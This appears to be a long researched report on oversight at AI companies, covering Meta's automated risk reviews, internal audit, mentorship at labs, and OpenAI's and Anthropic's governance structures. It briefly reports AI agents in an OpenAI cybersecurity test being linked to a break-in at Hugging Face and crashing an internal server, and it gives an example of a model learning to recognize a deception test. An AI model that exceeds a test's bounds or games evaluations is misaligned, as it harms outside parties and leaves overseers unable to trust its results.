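Meta's product reviews have a legal background. The company reached a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, the 2019 settlement also required stricter privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039.

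Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's risk reviews. They assessed whether a new feature for Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread dangerous content, and no update could go out to billions of users without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR investigation based on internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

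In the new process, a product team fills out a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements and can then launch. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. According to the documents, the team decides whether a human review is needed. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* relays a report from The Information that privacy staff might also lose their authority to delay launches. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

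Meta disputed much of this. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in an interview reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write down in advance the decisions that need no discussion, such as rules for deleting data, and the system applies them. Anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

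The two accounts differ on who sends a project to a human reviewer, but in both, the review starts with the team's own answers. Suppose a team adds a way to find new contacts and doesn't realize that strangers could use it to reach teenagers. The team may answer every question honestly and still give the system nothing to flag. A reviewer who had seen similar features go wrong might have asked about that risk. Meta has since come to rely somewhat less on the questionnaire. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that the system now also scans proposals and looks for problems while engineers write code.

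Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, argues that automation frees experts for difficult cases. Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. AI now usually makes the first pass, while the experts check its accuracy and focus on new or high-impact projects. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that companies wanting both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people must keep it in check.

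The argument is sound if the system sorts projects well. Suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them. The same number of experts could then spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 3,000. But if the system wrongly clears 1% of the other 27,000, 270 harmful changes reach users. Meta has said that it audits automated decisions. If it audited one in ten, it would find about 27 of those mistakes, some of them after launch. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so we would need to compare their error rate with the system's, but Protti gives neither.

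Automation also let Meta lower its costs by employing fewer experts. In October 2025 the company cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In a memo quoted by People Matters, Protti told staff that automation would free teams for "the most complex and high-impact challenges" and that Meta no longer needed as many roles in some areas.

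Former staff objected mainly to giving product teams more control. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company evaluates them on how quickly they launch, not primarily on privacy. Krieger saw room for some automation but said earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive thought faster launches with less opposition would create more harm. Another former employee called the plan almost "self-defeating" because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

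The employee argues that a quick review may save Meta less time than it seems, since fixing a product after a scandal is slow and expensive. But a product manager who launches on time gets the credit immediately, while other people may have to deal with any scandal years later.

By March 2026, Protti was describing manual review as "the fallback — not the default". That goes further than Meta's statement to NPR ten months earlier that it was automating only low-risk decisions. AI can fall short of such plans, as it has elsewhere at Meta. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, the company spent the first half of 2026 preparing to shrink many teams by as much as 60%, then dropped the most aggressive part of the plan because the technology did not work well enough.

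Meta's use of AI to moderate posts, which is separate from launch review, is also disputed. In November 2026 employees complained that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered that in its tests the newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting on violations. Both could be right, because a system can do better on average and still fail in the unusual cases where people are most useful. Meta wants its experts to handle such cases in launch review, so it is important that the system there recognizes them.

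### How exceptions become normal

The best-known explanation of how safety reviews decay comes from spaceflight. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber rings that should have sealed it. Engineers had found gas damage on these rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and cleared the shuttle to fly again. Every safe return seemed to confirm their judgment, and they gradually accepted more damage.

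The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They suspected that cold made the rings seal badly but couldn't prove it to managers who had grown used to damaged rings. The company's management overruled them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules and sincerely thought the shuttle was safe enough to fly, though many people believed they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Pressure to launch had gradually changed what everyone considered an acceptable risk.

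Microsoft's test in India only partly fits this explanation. Exceptions can start to become normal when a safety board fails to react, as Kokotajlo says this one did. He also said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. But only one bypass is known, and Microsoft maintains that the 2023 release did get approval. Microsoft also skipped the review, whereas NASA's engineers formally reviewed each exception. If Microsoft's managers knew they needed approval, their conduct is closer to the deliberate rule-breaking that Vaughan ruled out for Challenger.

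Her idea fits Google's model card better. Google saw nothing wrong with releasing an "experimental" model without a card, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caused no obvious disaster, so the next team in a hurry has a precedent. The habit can also spread between companies. Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. If every large developer publishes late or says little, a short card weeks after launch becomes normal without any company announcing a lower standard. The comparison is limited because a damaged ring was physical evidence of danger, while a missing report only leaves outsiders without evidence.

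Meta's leadership changed the rules openly, so a product team that accepts an instant decision isn't deviating from them. Vaughan's work is more useful here as a warning about the next few years. Thousands of automated approvals without visible harm will give Meta a reason to automate more, as safe flights gave NASA a reason to accept more damage. Sherman already expected the process to expand into accessibility and copyright. Harm from a privacy flaw or a feature that hurts teenagers can take years to surface, so a first year without visible harm would be weak evidence that Meta's system works.

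### Auditors who report to the board

People who have grown used to an exception are unlikely to report it, so the check has to come from someone outside the team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes internal audit, which is already common in other industries. In the Three Lines Model that the paper uses, product teams manage the risks of what they build, and risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report their findings to the board of directors.

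Internal auditors are employees, but they have no product to launch and can report bad news to the directors without going through the chief executive. They also judge whether the company's rules work, whereas the yearly outside check at Anthropic covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

An auditor could have caught the Indian test by comparing the models in use with the list of approvals. At OpenAI, an auditor could have told the directors how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had actually approved. Because OpenAI shared that board with Microsoft, its auditor would have needed a contractual right to see Microsoft's records. At Google, an auditor could have listed every public release without a model card and asked the directors whether they accepted the "experimental" exemption.

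Meta needs such auditors most. Following the guidance of compliance experts, it describes its entire company as "the first line of defence" (Meta). Under the new process, product teams do more of the checking that specialists used to do, and fewer specialists remain to challenge them. Auditors could draw a random sample of automated approvals, have experienced reviewers assess the same projects from scratch, and report the differences to the board. This would provide the error rates missing from Protti's account.

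Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can spot practices that don't work. Auditors who know little about AI might confirm that every form is complete but fail to notice that a test is useless. Auditors also have no power to stop a launch, so a critical audit may change nothing if the directors want the product out as badly as the managers do.

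*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions, including how much technical information auditors should see, whether outsiders should do some of the work, and how often to audit. Meta's settlement requires an independent privacy audit every other year, which would be too infrequent for release reviews. On that schedule, a company could finish the Indian test, launch Bing worldwide and release the next model before anyone looked at the first approval. Continuously checking releases against approvals would be fast enough, and most of that work requires only a list of releases, a list of approvals and someone the product team can't overrule.

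## Mentorship and training inside AI labs

An auditor can easily spot a missing approval but may overlook a safety test that measures the wrong thing. Researchers learn to spot a bad test largely by working beside people who have been fooled by one. This mentorship usually depends on habit and goodwill, so a lab can let it lapse without breaking any published promise.

### What a senior colleague passes on

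If a newcomer finds that a new training method cuts a model's deceptive answers from 20% to 2%, a senior researcher may suspect that the model has learned to recognize the test, and ask the newcomer to try questions that look nothing like it. After a few such conversations, the newcomer starts to distrust large, clean improvements on their own. Newcomers can learn when to stop an experiment in the same way. An experiment that has used three weeks of computing time without a clear result might still work in the fourth, and people who have abandoned many projects have a better sense of the odds.

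Objecting is harder to learn. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had a well-founded suspicion they couldn't prove. A newcomer with a similar worry about a model has to know whom to tell, how much evidence that person will want, and how late a warning can still change anything. Newcomers learn whether a written reporting procedure is safe to use by watching what happens to colleagues who use it.

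In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), engineers described some of this knowledge when asked about working with Claude. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Another engineer said they had a lot of "intrinsic information" about how their team's code worked, which Claude lacked unless someone spelled it out.

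Mentoring takes a lot of time at first. A senior researcher who spends five hours a week on a newcomer for six months gives up 130 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work. If the newcomer then saves the team 100 hours a year, the team comes out ahead only in the second year, and only if the newcomer is still there. A manager whose model is due in six weeks loses the researcher's time now and may never see the benefit. Mentoring can also shrink without anyone announcing a cut, as senior researchers postpone meetings and rush their comments.

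For these reasons, mentorship is likely to be dropped first when deadlines tighten. This conclusion is inferred from incentives, since no lab appears to have published its mentoring hours before and during a launch.

### Asking Claude first

Mentorship can also shrink because newcomers stop asking for help. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool.

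On average, the staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it, up from their estimates of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. By a less subjective measure, the number of code changes each engineer completed per day rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. They still supervised most of their work with Claude, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

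In the interviews, many people said they now went to Claude first with the questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. Another depended on the team 80% less than before, but still took the remaining, crucial questions to colleagues. About half reported no change in how their teams worked together. Several mentioned the effect on mentorship. One senior engineer was sad that junior people asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

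That engineer may be right about questions with a definite answer. But a senior colleague who hears a question also learns what the newcomer doesn't know, and can respond to a problem the newcomer hasn't noticed. If someone asks how to make a test run faster, Claude can speed it up, but a colleague may know that the team stopped trusting that test last month. Claude can't know that unless somebody wrote it down.

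Some staff also worried about losing their own skills. One pointed out that debugging by hand involves reading a lot of unrelated code, which teaches people how the whole system works. People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A few engineers occasionally did a task without Claude to stay sharp. Others saw little to worry about. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most gave that up without regret when better languages did it for them.

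The study is better evidence of what people at Anthropic had noticed than of how common those experiences were. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from posts in internal channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people, so people with strong views on Claude may be overrepresented. The answers were not anonymous and concerned the employer's product, and some relied on memories from a year earlier. The questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, asked about years of experience and number of direct reports, but Anthropic published no comparison of junior and senior staff, which could have shown whether newcomers in particular were losing contact with mentors. The models have also changed since August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among the company's best.

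### A trial of learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial of 52 programmers to test whether people learn less when they use AI, which interviews can't establish. All of them had used the programming language Python for over a year, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

The participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that kept running alongside other functions and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

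The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but still large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them.

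The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to find errors by having to fix their own, much as the Anthropic engineer had described.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

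| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
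| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Half of these 24 people were in groups that scored about as well as the participants without AI, or better. The seven who asked only about concepts also took no longer than people working without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. People who are good at learning may be more likely to ask for explanations, so the table doesn't prove that anyone could raise their score by copying that approach.

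In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, engineer and blogger Goedecke questioned whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers believed. The trial doesn't show that AI makes people slower, and its evidence on learning covers one library, about an hour of work and a quiz taken minutes later. The participants earned a flat fee and were told to hurry, so they had less reason to master Trio than someone who would need it at work the next day. They used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which complete whole tasks with less human involvement.

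Two other limits of the trial matter more for mentorship. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio but not to programming, although the AI users scored lower at every level of experience. The trial also had no group that learned from a person, so it compares AI help with working alone and can't show whether an assistant is a good substitute for a senior colleague.

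*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Companies have plenty of data on how people use AI at work, but these data record people using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire new skills, but not across a whole workforce. In the two studies, Anthropic observed real work without testing what anyone had learned, and Shen and Tamkin tested learning outside a real job. Neither study measured whether junior researchers at AI labs are becoming worse at judging experiments.

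### Programs that set time aside

A lab can protect training by giving it a fixed term, a budget and a named mentor. The Anthropic Fellows Program does this for people who want to do AI safety research, and Judy Hanwen Shen carried out the Trio trial as part of it. The program began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and now lasts four months. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. OpenAI's residency, whose first cohort started in April 2022, places people who don't yet work in AI on active research projects instead of giving them coursework. MATS, an independent nonprofit, pairs newcomers with mentors from many organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

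| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Residency | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 months | 12 weeks in summer 2026, about 10 in autumn |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $18,300 a month | $15,000 for the summer, $5,000 a month in autumn |
| Compute budget | About $15,000 a month | Unconfirmed | $12,000 for the summer, $8,000 a month in autumn |
| Participants | Over 200 since early 2025 | Unconfirmed | 446 in its first four years |
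| Participants per mentor | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About 1.2 |
| Later employment | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Full-time roles for some | About 80% work in AI safety or security |

MATS pays less than a third of what the two companies pay per month, though it also covers housing and meals.

These programs partly solve the problem that mentorship takes time now but brings benefits later. At Anthropic, mentors propose the projects, so within months they get help with questions they already want answered. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new methods of getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic describes that work as a key component of its ASL-3 protections. A mentor can justify spending time on such a project even when a launch is close.

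Anthropic wants each project to lead to something public, such as a paper, but four months is a short time to produce one. A fellow who finds out in the third month that an experiment won't work has learned something valuable but may have nothing to publish. Anthropic said in an advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, while its current page says that over 65% have published work. The two measures may differ, and recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the drop doesn't show that mentoring got worse as the program grew.

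The subjects have also widened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027: safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine-learning systems. Work on the last two can also help a company build stronger models faster.

OpenAI's residency is partly a recruiting tool. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) presents it as a response to rivals such as Meta, which was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Through the residency, OpenAI recruits people from fields like physics and neuroscience, who cost less than established AI researchers. In an undated copy of the residency's FAQ on the funding site Granted AI, OpenAI says it extends full-time offers to residents who perform well. But in the 2026 advertisement, as reproduced by Opportunity Desk (2025),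 OpenAI says it may consider some residents for these offers, depending on "performance and business needs", so a resident could do well and still have to leave.

MATS has published the most about its mentors, but its figures don't settle whether mentors are the bottleneck. In the winter of 2023–24 it had 63 participants and 20 mentors, about three participants per mentor. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the program's selection process, reports that by 2026 MATS was placing around 120 participants with around 100 mentors in each cohort. The number of mentors had grown fivefold while the number of participants had roughly doubled, which makes a severe shortage of people willing to mentor seem unlikely.

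But a list of mentors doesn't show how many hours each one gives. Many of them work at the labs, so a launch there can take up their time even though MATS has no launches of its own. MATS reduces the burden on mentors by also giving every participant a research manager. *Applying to MATS* says that participants settle on a project with their mentor in the first weeks, then check in regularly with both the mentor and the research manager.

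Demand for mentorship seems to exceed supply. In that winter cohort, 24% of participants said that without MATS they might have done alignment research with no mentor. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 to expand capacity, and calls the field one of the most "talent-constrained" in the world. A better measure of the shortage would be the number of applicants whom mentors wanted but had no time to supervise.

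The employment figures need similar care because people who apply to MATS usually want to work in AI safety already, so many of the 80% might have found such jobs anyway. *Where do MATS alumni go?* also warns that a 2025 survey of 123 former participants was voluntary and drew mostly engaged and successful alumni.

### Who checks code that AI wrote

Experienced staff now also have to spend time reviewing AI-generated code. According to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026), Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. The security failure in the title refers to a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, not to Google's code. In that report, AI-generated code in general passed security checks only 55% of the time.

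In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that "humans remain involved" and the overall process had not sped up significantly.

The 88% is the share of changes that a person steered, whether or not anyone checked them. A person can steer a change by telling an AI agent what to build and then never read the result, and a change that needed no steering may still get a careful review. Changes made without human steering could quickly become more common. If the 88% fell to 76%, their share would double, from 12% to 24%.

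That could happen soon. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing abilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His statement sounds more enthusiastic than the October report, but the two are compatible if AI does much of the work while overall progress continues at its earlier pace.

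Hale (2026) reported in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that review becomes the next bottleneck as AI makes writing code faster. An engineer who reviews ten changes a week at half an hour each spends five hours on review. If colleagues complete 67% more changes, as they did at Anthropic, the engineer has almost 17 to review and needs more than eight hours. Mentoring is an obvious place to find the extra time, unless the engineer keeps to five hours by spending 18 minutes on each change.

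Labs can use AI for the first review, and OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team already builds such tools. Someone still has to know what the AI reviewer tends to miss. Review is also one way senior engineers have traditionally taught junior ones. A comment on a newcomer's own code corrects their thinking, but if an AI agent wrote the code, the newcomer may just pass the comment on to the agent and learn little from it.

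### Whether experienced people stay

All of this depends on senior people staying at the lab, and the evidence on whether they do is the most limited. The labs don't routinely publish turnover rates. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, but he is a critic of the company, and his estimate covers one group in an unusual period. It can't be used to infer normal turnover at OpenAI or across the industry.

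Differences in the yearly attrition rate add up. If a lab has 100 experienced researchers and loses 10% of them each year, 73 are left after three years. If it loses 30% a year, only 34 are left. Fast growth also lowers the share of experienced staff. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, half are newcomers even if nobody leaves. If 20% of the original staff leave and the lab still doubles in size, newcomers make up 60%.

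Departures hurt the lab more than the field. A researcher who moves to a competitor still knows which results to distrust and when to stop an experiment. The old lab loses local knowledge, such as which of its tests have misled people before and which executive will listen to a warning. When people resign in protest, the lab may also lose the staff most willing to give warnings.

High turnover also weakens the case for training anyone. In the earlier example, a team recovers the 130 hours it spent on a newcomer only in the second year, so a manager who expects people to leave after one year has a reason not to train them. Labs could show whether turnover is that high by publishing the share of each team's staff who have been there at least two years. Anthropic's survey already asked respondents when they had joined the company.

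## OpenAI's nonprofit control and Anthropic's trust

A lab's rules on testing, research and training depend on its leaders keeping to them, and the directors can replace the leaders. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. A chief executive who delays a launch for safety therefore answers to directors elected by people who lose money from the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to change this by taking the power to elect most or all directors away from ordinary shareholders.

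Both are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this form lets Anthropic's board pursue profit together with the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. But it allows directors to put profit second without requiring them to, and if shareholders still elect the board, they can vote out directors who do so too often.

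### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors choose their own successors, so nobody can take control by buying it. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

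OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Its 2025 competitor clause is almost the reverse, since it concerns careless rivals. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that doesn't mind losing to a safe rival has an enmity of zero and no reason to cut corners.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it is not known to have acted on the promise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found the clause still on the company's website but little sign of how OpenAI now regards it. By then OpenAI was competing for customers and investors with Anthropic, its closest competitor, which also describes safety as its purpose.

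In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. Under a hypothetical cap of 20 times the original investment, an investor whose $1 billion grew to $50 billion would keep $20 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $30 billion. A cap like this takes nothing from investors unless the company is extremely successful. Once they reach the cap, they gain nothing from further growth, so they have less reason to oppose a delay.

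OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when the company was worth about $500 billion. Like Anthropic's pledge to pause, the cap was easiest to accept while it was unlikely to matter, and it was dropped as it became more likely to matter.

### The firing of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board afterward.

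The directors had the legal right to do what they did, and no shareholder could outvote them. But in practice they needed the consent of staff, who could resign, and investors, who could withhold money. Without either group, the board would have controlled a company unable to pursue its mission. Many employees also owned shares, so a collapse would have cost them a lot of money.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the firing. The crisis therefore didn't directly test whether the board could stop a dangerous product, and staff might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them alarming test results. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a launch is safe. The directors relied on Altman for information about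 safety reviews, and he had overstated what the joint board with Microsoft had approved.

Altman's removal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### The conditions set by Delaware and California

OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pushed for changes. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to. In late October, both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a long list of conditions.

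The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It may own a smaller share now, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the earlier owners kept about 86% of the company. Not For Private Gain calculates that this would leave the Foundation with 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

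Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on the size of its stake. These shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the business or much of its property, issue more Class N shares, create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, or weaken the Class N rights.

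The Foundation's board can change the arrangement largely on its own, and could even give up its Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan. But the memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop the plan.

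The most unusual condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. For example, OpenAI's directors may not count lost revenue as a reason against delaying a model that failed a safety test.

This rule depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies. Moving chips from alignment research to a product might too, but managers could treat that as an ordinary budget question, as they apparently did with the Superalignment team.

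The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety practices and halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. It can also overrule the chief executive's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

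Kolter's position matters because the two boards are otherwise nearly the same. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. One of them was Altman, so he sat on the board that appoints the directors who oversee him. The campaign also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

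The memorandum's remedies for these conflicts are modest. People who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. At least one director besides Kolter also had to be serving only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition, but California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

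Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said that because so many directors serve on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### How the safety committee has used its power

In May 2026, Kolter gave the only public account of the committee's interventions when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the dates of the delays and the reasons for them are unknown.

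When the restructuring was approved, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two formal delays described in the testimony are some evidence that it has. But the committee is not known to have stopped a release permanently, and a company might accept a short delay much more readily than a long one. It is unconfirmed whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

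The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different limit, because it began during a test and the committee is best known for its power over releases. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, but it can intervene only if someone tells it what is happening. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI said after the break-in that the committee would oversee the investigation, but it is unknown whether anyone had informed the committee beforehand.

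The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That is hard to reconcile with the settlement, which gives the Foundation's committee final authority over safety.

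Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, interprets the evidence critically but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private, so the committee may have more support than outsiders can see. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and could use it to clarify how much support the committee has. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has published it.

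### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, argued that it had betrayed its mission when it added a for-profit business. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and direct up to $134 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, and its other founders said Musk had known about their plans.

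After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict on May 18, 2026, and dismissed his claims. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal, but the outcome of any appeal is unconfirmed.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, because Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue (Fortune, 2026). Such deadlines can make promises meant to last for decades hard to enforce. A company can move away from its purpose in small steps, each too minor to justify a lawsuit, and the deadline for challenging the first steps may pass before the full change is obvious. The attorneys general can more easily enforce OpenAI's current promises, because the company must tell them about major changes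 in advance and meet regularly with California's officials.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company, and it holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits. According to Anthropic, these shares let the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number would increase in stages depending on the date and how much money the company had raised. The trust was to be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027.

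By October 2026, Anthropic's trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one of the four was empty. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and the trust hadn't replaced him. The trust's remaining directors were Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

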